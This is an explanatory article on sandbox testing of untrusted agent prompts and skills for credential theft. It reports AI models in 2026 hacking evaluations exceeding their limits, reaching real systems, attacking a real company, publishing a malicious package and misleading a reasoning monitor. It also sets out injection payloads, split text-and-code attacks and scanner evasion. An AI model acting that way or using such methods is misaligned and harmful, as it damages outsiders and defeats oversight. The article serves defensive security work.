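# Running Untrusted Prompts in a Sandbox to Detect Data Theft and Credential Leaks: Methods, Costs and Limits

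## Why suspect prompts are run and not only read

Sandbox testing is a computer-security method for checking suspect prompts. A tester has an AI system carry out the prompt in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and records what the system reads, writes and sends. If one of the fake keys ends up on a stranger's server, the tester learns that the prompt is dangerous without losing anything real.

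The method exists because of agents. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only writes text, an agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands or send requests over the internet. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, and a model cannot reliably distinguish material it should work on from instructions it should follow. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text, placed in a web page or an email for instance, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. An untrusted prompt is any text from an unverified source that a model will read and may obey.

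Researchers have mostly measured one kind of untrusted prompt, the skill. A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability such as editing spreadsheets or querying a database. The instructions are usually in a plain text file called SKILL.md. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, added skills in October 2025. By January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) could collect 98,380 of them for *Do Not Mention This to the User* from two public registries that did not vet their listings. There is much less evidence on single messages, emails and web pages, and results for skills apply to them only partly, since a skill often includes code and an email usually does not.

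### Theft and carelessness

A credential is something a person or program presents to prove that it may use a service, such as a password, an access token, or an API key (a string of characters that identifies a customer to an online service). The machine on which an agent works usually holds many credentials, in settings files and in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives to the programs it starts. A skill runs on that machine with the user's own privileges. Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw* points out that a malicious skill therefore does not need to break in, because the agent already has the credentials. The attacker's only remaining step is exfiltration, which means moving data to a recipient who is not entitled to it.

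Most leaks, though, involve no attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills from a large marketplace and filtered them with software. They ran 3,156 candidates in sandboxes with fake credentials and reviewed by hand the 1,427 that showed something suspicious. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, 437 (84.0%) caused by negligence and 83 (16.0%) by malice.

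The most common careless fault is a line that prints a token to the screen, which a developer adds while testing and forgets to remove. In ordinary software this is untidy, but in an agent, the framework feeds printed output back into the model's context, the text it takes as input. Anyone who can put a question to the agent can then ask for the token. Faults of this sort made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that Chen and colleagues traced to negligence. Users also put secrets into the context when they paste a key into a chat. Once a secret is there it can spread, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists the places where copies may end up: the stored conversation, execution traces, messages to other agents, and the output that users see.

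A tester has to distinguish theft from carelessness because they call for different responses. A marketplace should remove a thief's skill and ban its author, while a careless author needs a bug report. Either kind of skill can put a fake key where it does not belong, so the sandbox record often shows only that a leak happened, and the tester has to work out the motive from the code and documentation.

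### A weather skill, step by step

Suppose someone publishes a skill described as providing weather forecasts for any city. Its SKILL.md explains how to query a public weather service, but the setup notes further down include an instruction to read the cloud access key stored on the machine and post it to an outside address. That instruction is the payload, the harmful part of an untrusted prompt. A payload "fires" when an agent carries it out.

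The example is invented, but it closely resembles two real skills. Chen and colleagues describe a skill called weather-data-fetcher, since removed, whose description advertised forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) documents another fake weather tool, rankaj, that did the same with the agent's settings file. Both real skills used code to steal the data, whereas the invented one uses its text to get the agent to steal it.

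To start a test, the tester submits the skill, chooses a model to run it and writes a request for the model to answer. Permiso's commercial service, SandyClaw, works this way. The request should be innocent. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills whose behaviour was confirmed by running each one, matched each request to the skill's advertised purpose because a real victim would trigger the skill that way. In this example, the tester could ask, "What will the weather be in Oslo tomorrow?"

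The tester next does a sandbox run, in which an agent executes the untrusted prompt once in an isolated, monitored environment. This agent, called the test agent, consists of a model and its tools. It loads the weather skill, reads SKILL.md and fetches the forecast. If it also follows the setup note, it opens the file with the cloud key and posts the contents to the outside address. The key is a decoy credential, a fake that the tester planted so that its appearance elsewhere would reveal a leak.

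Monitors record all this as it happens. SandyClaw logs the model's actions, network requests, lookups of internet addresses, file writes and attempts to read environment variables, and it decrypts encrypted traffic inside the sandbox. That list comes from the vendor, but *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), an academic paper that tested its own attack against SandyClaw and other defences, gives much the same one. *MalSkillBench* monitors every process that the agent starts and every process that those start in turn, but it leaves out traffic to the model provider's servers, which any agent must contact to use the model. For the weather skill, the record would contain a request to the weather service, a read of the cloud key file, and a message sending the fake key to an unknown address.

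Last, a person or program has to decide whether a transmission is a leak. Sending a credential off the machine isn't enough to make it one, because many legitimate skills do so. A paid weather service, for example, expects its own key with every request. Of the 1,427 skills that Chen and colleagues reviewed by hand, 907 were harmless because the skill had declared the transmission and needed it to work. They count a transmission as a leak if the skill's stated function neither declares nor requires the recipient. The weather skill leaks by this definition, because its description doesn't mention the outside address and a forecast doesn't require a cloud key.

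Had the test agent ignored the setup note, the record would show a forecast and nothing else.

### An inheritance from malware analysis

Security staff call running a suspect prompt "detonation", a term borrowed, like the method, from malware analysis. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) reports that anti-virus companies were receiving thousands of new samples a day, while analysts still wrote most signatures (the patterns that identify known malware) by hand. Running the samples automatically offered a quick way to tell new threats from variants of old ones. Two years later, *Full System Emulation* (Kruegel, 2014) described sandboxes moving from an aid for human analysts to the core of automatic detection. Sandboxes can catch malware nobody has seen before because they judge activity and need no earlier copy to match.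 The US standards agency NIST now includes "detonation chambers" in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. These are isolated environments in which an organisation opens email attachments, runs suspicious applications and follows links before they can reach its users. The method transfers imperfectly to agents, because a computer executes a program's instructions as they stand, whereas a model reads a skill's instructions and may or may not act on them, so the same text can take effect in one run and do nothing in the next.

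### What a reader of the files misses

A static scanner inspects a prompt or skill without running it, which costs less than running it. Some scanners look for known patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a file. Others ask a language model whether the text looks safe, and several do both.

Judging a detector requires both its detection rate, or recall, which is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner in its default setting on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner detected 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 55%. In a marketplace where 5 skills in every 1,000 are malicious, roughly the proportion in the sample of Chen and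 colleagues, those rates would produce about 550 false alarms and 4 or 5 real finds per 1,000 skills. The false-positive rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless skills and the scanner's configuration. Another team measured only 2% for the same scanner on a different set of harmless skills.

False alarms are hard to avoid because the same act can be routine or criminal. Liu and colleagues note that reading environment variables may be ordinary configuration or the first step in a theft, and the file alone often doesn't show which. Their pattern search, meant as a first filter, flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills. They ran all 4,287 with fake keys in place. Only 762 did anything suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 of those as malicious, fewer than 4% of the skills the filter had flagged.

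Missed attacks have other causes. An author can write the harmful instructions in ordinary language, which contains no suspicious code to match. An author can also split the attack between text and code, so that the text asks the agent to pass a password to a script and the script secretly forwards it elsewhere. Neither half looks suspicious on its own. Chen and colleagues found that 76.3% of their leaking skills could be recognised only by reading text and code together. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, report that the worst existing tool they tried missed 89% of malicious skills of these kinds. Some harmful content is also absent from the files because the skill downloads it when it runs.

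ClawHavoc, the best-known attack on a skill marketplace, took place on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. It relied on plain-language instructions to download malware. Early in 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They were disguised as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and software updaters, and their professional documentation included a "Prerequisites" section with an instruction to install a helper program first. On Windows the helper was a trojan that logged keystrokes. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Legitimate software often has prerequisites too, and the stealer was not in the package, so a careful reader of the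 skill would have found only an install instruction and a link.

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub had risen to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Hossain and colleagues put the campaign at 1,184 skills. ClawHub responded by adding two scanning services. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then monitored the site from February to May and still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged with a new server, and one of those two had a verdict of "Pass". These five cases don't establish a failure rate, but they show that a well-documented trick could get through again three months later.

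An attacker who studies the scanner can evade it far more often. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 622 real malicious skills without changing their behaviour. Cisco's scanner detected 98.6% of the originals but only 10.1% of the disguised versions. The researchers had tuned the disguise against that scanner, so the drop shows what a determined attacker can achieve, not what the average malicious skill does today. But the scanner's rules are public, and the tuning needs no special access. SkillDetonate, the sandbox auditor that Ji and colleagues built, detected fewer of the originals (87.6%) but far more of the disguised versions (83.8%).

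Evading scanners also takes little work. The consultancy Trail of Bits got malicious skills past Cisco's scanner and those of two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. According to its report *The sorry state of skill distribution*, three of its four test skills took less than an hour to devise and build. Its engineers also found that some of Anthropic's own document-editing skills do something that looks thoroughly malicious out of context. They recommend that organisations stop using open marketplaces for sensitive work and keep a short list of skills from known sources, rather than that everyone run sandboxes. That is sound advice for a company with a security team, but someone still has to decide which skills go on the list.

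The most direct evidence that running suspect prompts helps comes from Truong-Le and colleagues, who tested the same AI judge with and without the record of a sandbox run. Adding the record raised the judge's F1 score from 0.70, when it was given only the contents of each skill, to 0.85. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

### Testing a prompt and containing an agent

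"Sandbox" has a second meaning in this field that is easily confused with a testing sandbox. Many companies also run their working agents in a sandbox, which limits the files the agent may open and its egress, the network traffic that leaves the environment. The agent is doing real work for a real user, perhaps with real credentials, and the sandbox limits the damage if a malicious prompt takes control of the agent. A testing sandbox holds no real work and should hold no real secrets. Its purpose is to learn what the prompt does, so the tester hopes that the payload runs.

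Containment and testing have opposite aims, so they lead to different sandbox designs. Blocking the weather skill's message to the outside address is a complete success for containment, even if nobody learns what the message contained, but a silent block destroys the evidence a test needs. Truong-Le and colleagues used a sandbox that blocked dangerous actions but logged each blocked command with the reason. Their system counted a blocked command as a sign of intent if it could trace the command to the skill's own files.

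Containment is still needed after a skill passes its test. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a run without visible harm is not enough to call a skill benign, and some malware has long been able to detect a sandbox and hide its harmful behaviour there. If the test was wrong, the containment around the working agent is the remaining protection.

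## The isolated environment and its own failures

A testing sandbox has to let a payload run without harming anyone, including strangers on the internet. Testers build the sandbox in layers, starting with the host, which is the real machine. An isolation layer on the host creates a separate space that looks to the agent like its own computer. The tester puts the agent, its tools, the suspect prompt and some fake files and accounts in that space, then decides what network it can reach and attaches a recorder. Each of these choices affects both what the test can find and how safe it is.

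### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Isolation technologies differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the suspect code can reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and network connections. Programs use system calls to request these from the kernel.

A container is a group of programs that the kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine, with its own view of files and processes. Both *MalSkillBench* and SkillDetonate run their containers with Docker. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out. Malicious code can break out through one exploitable flaw in that kernel, or through a careless setting that gives the container too much access.

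Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs in user space, as an ordinary program without the real kernel's privileges. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts: Sentry, which answers most system calls itself, and Gofer, which handles access to files. Malicious code that exploits a flaw in Sentry controls only Sentry. To reach the host, it needs a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that Sentry still uses. Because gVisor still depends on the host's kernel, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a full virtual machine. The same paper notes that gVisor lacks some system calls, so some programs do not run on it. A malicious payload that crashes for this reason during a test can look harmless.

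A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps separate it from the host. Software such as Firecracker creates small virtual machines that start quickly enough for every job to have its own. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that code that takes over the kernel inside would still have to defeat the virtual machine monitor to escape. The monitor is the host program that runs the machine and supplies its virtual disk and network card. Firecracker imitates only a few such devices, which leaves less code to attack. Amazon uses it to run customers' programs, as do E2B and Vercel, two companies that rent out sandboxes for agents. Kata Containers runs each container inside a small virtual machine.

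A skill can steal a credential without escaping the sandbox. The weather skill's payload reads a file and sends it, which it can do inside any of these sandboxes. The stronger boundaries protect against skills that carry exploit code and against capable test agents that try to escape. For detection, the choice of operating system may matter more. Of 703 real malicious skills, Ji and colleagues kept the 622 whose effects they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. A skill that delivers a Windows trojan, for example, can do little there.

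### Network access

A sandbox is safest with no network access. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. One of its modes uses WebAssembly, a program format in which code can access only what the host provides. The host provides selected environment variables and one folder, and by default it denies or mediates network access. If the tester turns on a network monitor, the system records each refused connection and its destination.

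Cut off like this, the weather skill could still read the cloud key and try to send it, but it could not harm outsiders unless the isolation failed. The record would show an attempt to reach an unknown address, but not the key, because the message never left. A payload that downloads its harmful part, as the ClawHavoc skills did, would fail to download it and do nothing more.

Few agents can work without a network connection, because their models usually run on a provider's servers. The tester has to leave the connection to those servers open, and the agent needs a real key to use it. This key may be the only real secret in the test. In *Tracekit Box* the sandbox holds a placeholder, and a relay on the host replaces it with the real key in requests to the correct servers. The relay blocks the key and the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it can read, and it removes the key from replies.

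Testers can also connect the sandbox to imitations of outside services. A stand-in accepts the payload's message and sends a plausible reply, so the theft finishes and the recorder captures the contents, while nothing reaches a real server. A stand-in cannot supply anything that only the attacker's server has, such as a second piece of malware, but it can help where a live connection fails. Ji and colleagues found that some real malicious skills did nothing in their tests because the attacker's server was dead or because the sandbox lacked an account that the skill needed. They recommend a shared standard environment with fake network services, like those that malware analysts have.

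A filtered relay forwards traffic to approved destinations and blocks the rest. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime filters by domain name, and NVIDIA's OpenShell checks each outgoing request against a policy. A tester could approve only the real weather service, so that the agent still gets its forecast. If the relay accepts a forbidden message before discarding it, the tester also learns what the message contained. The payload can still misuse any destination the tester approved. For instance, it can post stolen data or spam on an approved site where anyone may post.

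SkillDetonate gives the agent a direct connection. Ji and colleagues explain that their method traces data inside the operating system, so they don't need a relay that decrypts traffic. When the agent opens a sensitive file, it receives a meaningless marker instead of the contents. This limits what the tester can lose, because the agent never holds a real secret from those files. The markers don't protect outsiders, because a payload with a direct connection can do almost anything it could do from a victim's machine, including attacking other computers.

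Permiso's SandyClaw intercepts traffic instead, which shows the tester what a payload sends but protects outsiders only if the relay also stops the message.

### Real tools and simulated services

An agent's tools often act on services such as email, calendars or shared documents. A tester who gives the agent the real tools needs an account with each service, and the agent's actions there have real effects. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that if OpenAI tested unreleased models on live systems, the tests could cause the leaks and damage they are meant to predict.

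ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by using a language model to simulate the services. The agent sends a request as usual, and the second model writes a reply that a real service might have given. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 144 test cases. This took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for real sandboxes. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found to be real risks, so nearly a third were false alarms.

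The main weakness of a model that simulates a service is keeping track of what each action changes. A real service keeps a database, and every action changes it in definite ways. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of a simulated service, the code of one of its tools and a request, and asked for the reply and the resulting changes. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the request changed nothing, but the best model was right only 23% of the time when it changed something. The replies often looked fine even when the state was wrong. In cases with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the correct reply in 50 to 64% of their failures. The models, among them GPT-5.4, ran without extended reasoning, and stronger ones have appeared since.

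A simulator that contradicts itself could spoil the test of a theft that takes several steps. Suppose a payload tells the agent to share a private document with an outside account and then email the link. The simulator may confirm the sharing and then describe the document as private. The agent may then give up, and the tester would record a failed attack, though the cause of the failure would not exist outside the simulation.

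Simulators are more realistic when they are based on the recorded behaviour of the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes simulators of this kind, written in ordinary code. On 50 real exchanges with the office software Lark, their replies were about three times as similar to the originals as those of a simulator that relied on documentation. Such code also tracks state properly, but someone has to write it for each service.

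Williams and colleagues still used a language model as the simulator but gave it better material, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI's employees working with its coding agent, Codex. The simulator could run commands in a copy of the original code, consult the original session, look up past replies from the same tools and read from live services without changing them. A judging model then tried to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study aimed to forecast how often new models misbehave and did not test the detection of malicious prompts. Its approach should still carry over to that task, with the sandbox actually running whatever it can, such as file operations and scripts, and the model simulating only the services outside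 it.

### Seeding, resetting and recording

An empty sandbox contains nothing to steal, so the tester adds fake files, settings and accounts. A fixed set catches payloads that search the usual places, but others act only when they find a particular resource. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore tailors the fakes to each skill. It first checks the skill's files for behaviour that goes beyond the advertised purpose, then adds the smallest fake resource that would let this behaviour happen. If the run reveals a further condition, the next run can meet that too.

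One tested skill was supposed to delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. The system put fake files in the relevant folder and gave no confirmation, but the skill deleted them anyway. Without planted resources, the system's average F1 score on two collections of skills fell from 0.96 to 0.85. Planting them also makes the sandbox look more like a real user's machine, which helps against payloads that check whether they are being tested.

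A run can leave traces that distort the next one. The payload may have changed a setting, planted a file or used up the one-time code it was targeting. Testers therefore start each run from the same saved state. With containers and small virtual machines, they can discard the whole environment and create a fresh copy. *Sandlock* (2026), a lighter tool for confining agents' code on Linux, captures a program's file changes so that the user can inspect them, then keep or discard them. Simulated services need resetting too, or a document shared in the first run may still be shared in the second. Resetting the sandbox cannot undo effects outside it, such as an email sent to a real address.

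The monitoring programs need protection from the code they monitor. In *MalSkillBench*, they run in the same container as the agent. This is convenient, and it did no harm in a project that mostly tested its own attacks, but a payload with enough privileges in that container could stop the monitors or edit their logs. SkillDetonate records system calls from the kernel, below anything the agent runs, and a separate file layer handles every file access. The kernel recording works because a container's system calls go to the host's kernel. A virtual machine handles them in its own kernel, where the host can't record them directly, so its stronger isolation makes detailed recording harder. A tester who uses a virtual machine has to either place a recorder inside it and send the log out continuously, or monitor only the network and the disk from outside.

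### Isolation failures in 2026

The most serious failures of the year happened in tests of hacking ability, in which the developers had told their models to break into computers. These tests weren't checking suspect prompts, but they used the same kind of sandbox, and the same errors could occur in any such sandbox.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among runs that its first search had missed.

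Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their environments, because a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompts described the environments as simulations without internet access. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments, and the error came from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed it until the review, although the earliest incident dated from January.

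The failures harmed outsiders. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

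In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong and said the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore cannot rely on the test agent to notice that the isolation has failed and act accordingly.

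Deliberately giving a model internet access carries a similar risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute connected Mythos 5 to the live internet for a test and reported in August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions there. Filters can also fail. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations.

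Tests of suspect prompts are less exposed in some respects than the runs behind Anthropic's incidents, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and used models without their usual safeguards against hacking. *MalSkillBench* stops each run after 6 minutes, and Ji and colleagues stop theirs after 15. But a few minutes are enough to send an email or upload a file, and an attacker may have written the instructions being tested.

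### Checks that would have caught the errors

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company now asks its testing partners to run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model's provider, the key for that connection should be kept outside the sandbox, and the tester should verify this setup before every evaluation.

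A tester can verify the isolation simply by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirming that the attempt fails and that the recorder logs it. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in all four of Anthropic's incidents before a model used it. It would not have revealed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models exploited. To find hidden weaknesses, Anthropic recommends having the model look for a way out before the real test, without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

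The company also advises checking that the task is possible, because an agent that cannot finish its task tends to look for other ways to do it. For the weather skill, this means checking that the agent can get a forecast for Oslo, from the real service or a stand-in.

While a test runs, a monitor should watch the agent's actions and network traffic and end the run if it goes out of bounds. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which examined the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Such claims are less likely to mislead a monitor that checks a log of connections to real outside addresses.

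Anthropic also recommends that testers set limits in the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. This advice suits prompt testing less well, because the instruction could lead the agent to refuse the payload that the tester wants to observe. The tester would do better to enforce the limit in the network and leave the agent's instructions as an ordinary user would write them.

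## The model that runs the prompt and how often the attack fires

A sandbox run records what one model did with the suspect text on one occasion. A test agent that ignores the weather skill's setup note leaves a clean record, but the user's model may obey the note. The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how readily the test agent follows such instructions, how often the tester repeats the run, and whether the request leads the agent to the payload.

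### How often current models obey an injection

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports the share of injection attempts that succeeded against several models. The table shows these figures with the models' extended reasoning on and Anthropic's separate injection filters off.

| Model | Coding, older attacker | Coding, newer attacker | Screen control | Web browsing |
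|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

The security company Gray Swan supplied the automated attackers for the coding and screen-control tests. Both coding attackers had trained on the 40 scenarios used in the test, and they got 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the victim's exact configuration and risk being caught with every attempt.

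Even so, the table shows that it is hard to call a model "robust" or "susceptible" in general. On identical scenarios, Opus 5 resisted the older coding attacker 97% of the time but obeyed the newer one 91% of the time. Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to inject in three of the four columns, but in screen control it obeyed about twelve times as often as Opus 5.

Models from other developers were easier to inject on a separate Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they worked across many models. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most of the other models.

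These figures are for instructions hidden in material such as web pages and files. A skill's payload probably fires more often, because the agent loads SKILL.md as instructions it is supposed to follow. Ji and colleagues ran each skill in a single session, using the open-source agent opencode and a DeepSeek model, and exposed 98% of the undisguised malicious skills in one purpose-built collection.

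The model that answers may also differ from the one the tester selected. Anthropic's classifiers redirect some requests to an older model because they look related to hacking or biology. In the test with the older coding attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. A skill that handles credentials could well trigger the same redirection. In Gray Swan's earlier tests, runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. A tester should therefore log which model answered each request, and with what settings.

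### The user's model, a gullible model or several

Users most immediately want to know whether a prompt would harm them, and testing with their own model answers that. The tester should also copy the user's agent software and its safeguards, since these change the result. In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 once Anthropic had turned on all its protections. But the result no longer applies when the user changes models, and it is of little use to anyone else. A marketplace serves users with many different models, so it needs to know whether a skill contains an attack at all, and a test agent that resists the payload can let the attack go unnoticed.

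*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning by training a model to be easy to inject. It builds on an existing method called known-answer detection. The detector prompts a model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then appends the suspect text. If the model repeats the string, the detector treats the text as clean. Otherwise, the text probably contained an instruction that diverted the model. Ordinary models are mediocre at this because they sometimes resist the injection and repeat the string anyway. In the paper's tests, known-answer detection missed up to 21% of attacks written by an optimisation program and, on one task, wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts.

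The training is a game between a detector and an attacker, with two alternating steps. First, the researchers optimise injected prompts so that the detection model still repeats the string while the application's own model obeys the injection. Then they retrain the detection model so that it fails to repeat the string on those prompts but still repeats it when the text is clean. They assume the attacker knows everything about the detector except the random string. Across nine existing kinds of attack, the resulting detector missed at most 7% and raised almost no false alarms.

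It did worse when the attacker wanted the application to do its normal task but get the answer wrong. For example, a spammer can word a post so that the model in a spam filter labels it harmless, without including any instruction that would divert the detection model.

DataSentinel suits web pages and emails, which should contain no instructions for the model. It would probably flag almost any skill, because a skill consists of instructions. It also shows only that a text diverts a model, so a tester still needs a sandbox run to learn whether the diversion leads to theft. Sandbox testing can still borrow the idea of using a separate, easily diverted model. DataSentinel's detection model does no work for the user, so its weakness harms nobody. An easily diverted test agent is just as acceptable if the secrets are fake and the isolation holds.

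The model must be capable enough to complete the attack as well as susceptible to it. If a payload tells the agent to find a key, encode it and upload it in pieces, an old or small model may start following the instructions but fail partway through.

Using several models protects the tester against relying on one in which the payload rarely fires. If the payload fires with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 in three models, one run with each has a chance of 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99), or about 38%, of exposing it. Three runs with the most susceptible model have a chance of about 66%, so a tester who knows which model that is does better to use it alone. But testers seldom know, because the rankings change with the attack, and one run with the least susceptible model has only a 1% chance.

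It makes sense to look for payloads with a capable agent that readily follows malicious instructions, or with several different models if no such agent is available. If a payload fires, a second set of runs with the user's model shows how exposed that user is. The skill is still unacceptable if the user's model resists the attack, since an instruction to steal a cloud key is malicious whether or not a model follows it.

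### What repeated runs can show

Suppose that a payload fires with probability p in each run. One run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the payload fire at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a payload fires in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it never fires in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once, the tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up. A payload that fires in 30% of runs needs 9 runs, one that fires in 10% needs 29, and one that fires in 1% needs 299. The cost rises in proportion to the number of runs.

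A payload that rarely fires can still be useful to an attacker because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is 63%. A tester would need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that payload fire, so realistic testing will almost always miss it.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after n clean runs. Setting (1 − p)^n, the probability of n clean runs, equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After a hundred clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the firing rate is below about 3%. After ten, the limit is 26% (the approximation gives 30%). A single clean run, the most common kind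 of test, excludes only rates above 95%.

The bound applies only to the firing rate under the test conditions. The probability that the prompt is harmless also depends on how common malicious prompts are. If 5 skills in 1,000 are malicious and their payloads fire in 30% of runs, one clean run lowers the probability that a given skill is malicious from 0.5% to 0.35%. Nine clean runs lower it to about 0.02%.

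Repeating runs also gives a harmless skill more chances to trigger a false alarm. SkillDetonate wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless skills in one collection after one session each. If those errors were random and independent, and a single alarm were enough to reject a skill, nine runs would wrongly flag about 17% and 29 runs about 44%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a harmless skill that looks suspicious in one run is likely to look suspicious in the next, while most harmless skills never look suspicious. A tester who plans to repeat runs should measure the false-positive rate for the whole series.

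### Why ten runs may be worth little more than one

All of these calculations assume independent runs with the same p. This assumption often fails, sometimes because of the test itself. A model set to always choose its most likely output may produce nearly the same run each time. If the sandbox lacks an account that the payload needs, the payload will fail in every run. Runs also aren't independent if the tester doesn't reset the environment between them.

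Applying the formula to an average rate over many attacks can also overstate how many of them repeated runs will expose. If half the payloads in a collection always fire and half never do, the average rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that ten runs will expose 99.9% of them. Ten runs would actually expose half, the same as one run.

Anthropic's results show the same pattern in a milder form. The older coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt had had that chance, 200 attempts would have succeeded at least once in practically every scenario, but all 200 failed in 9 of the 40. In the browser test, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once in about 26 scenarios, but the successes were concentrated in 10.

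An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, is an even clearer example. VentureBeat reported from the model's February 2026 system card that attacks on screen-control tasks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent with a constant success rate, the cumulative rate would have passed 95% after 16 attempts and reached almost exactly 100% after 200. The attacker may have changed the wording between attempts, while a tester repeats one fixed text. If rewording did not succeed in every scenario, repeating the same text is unlikely to do better.

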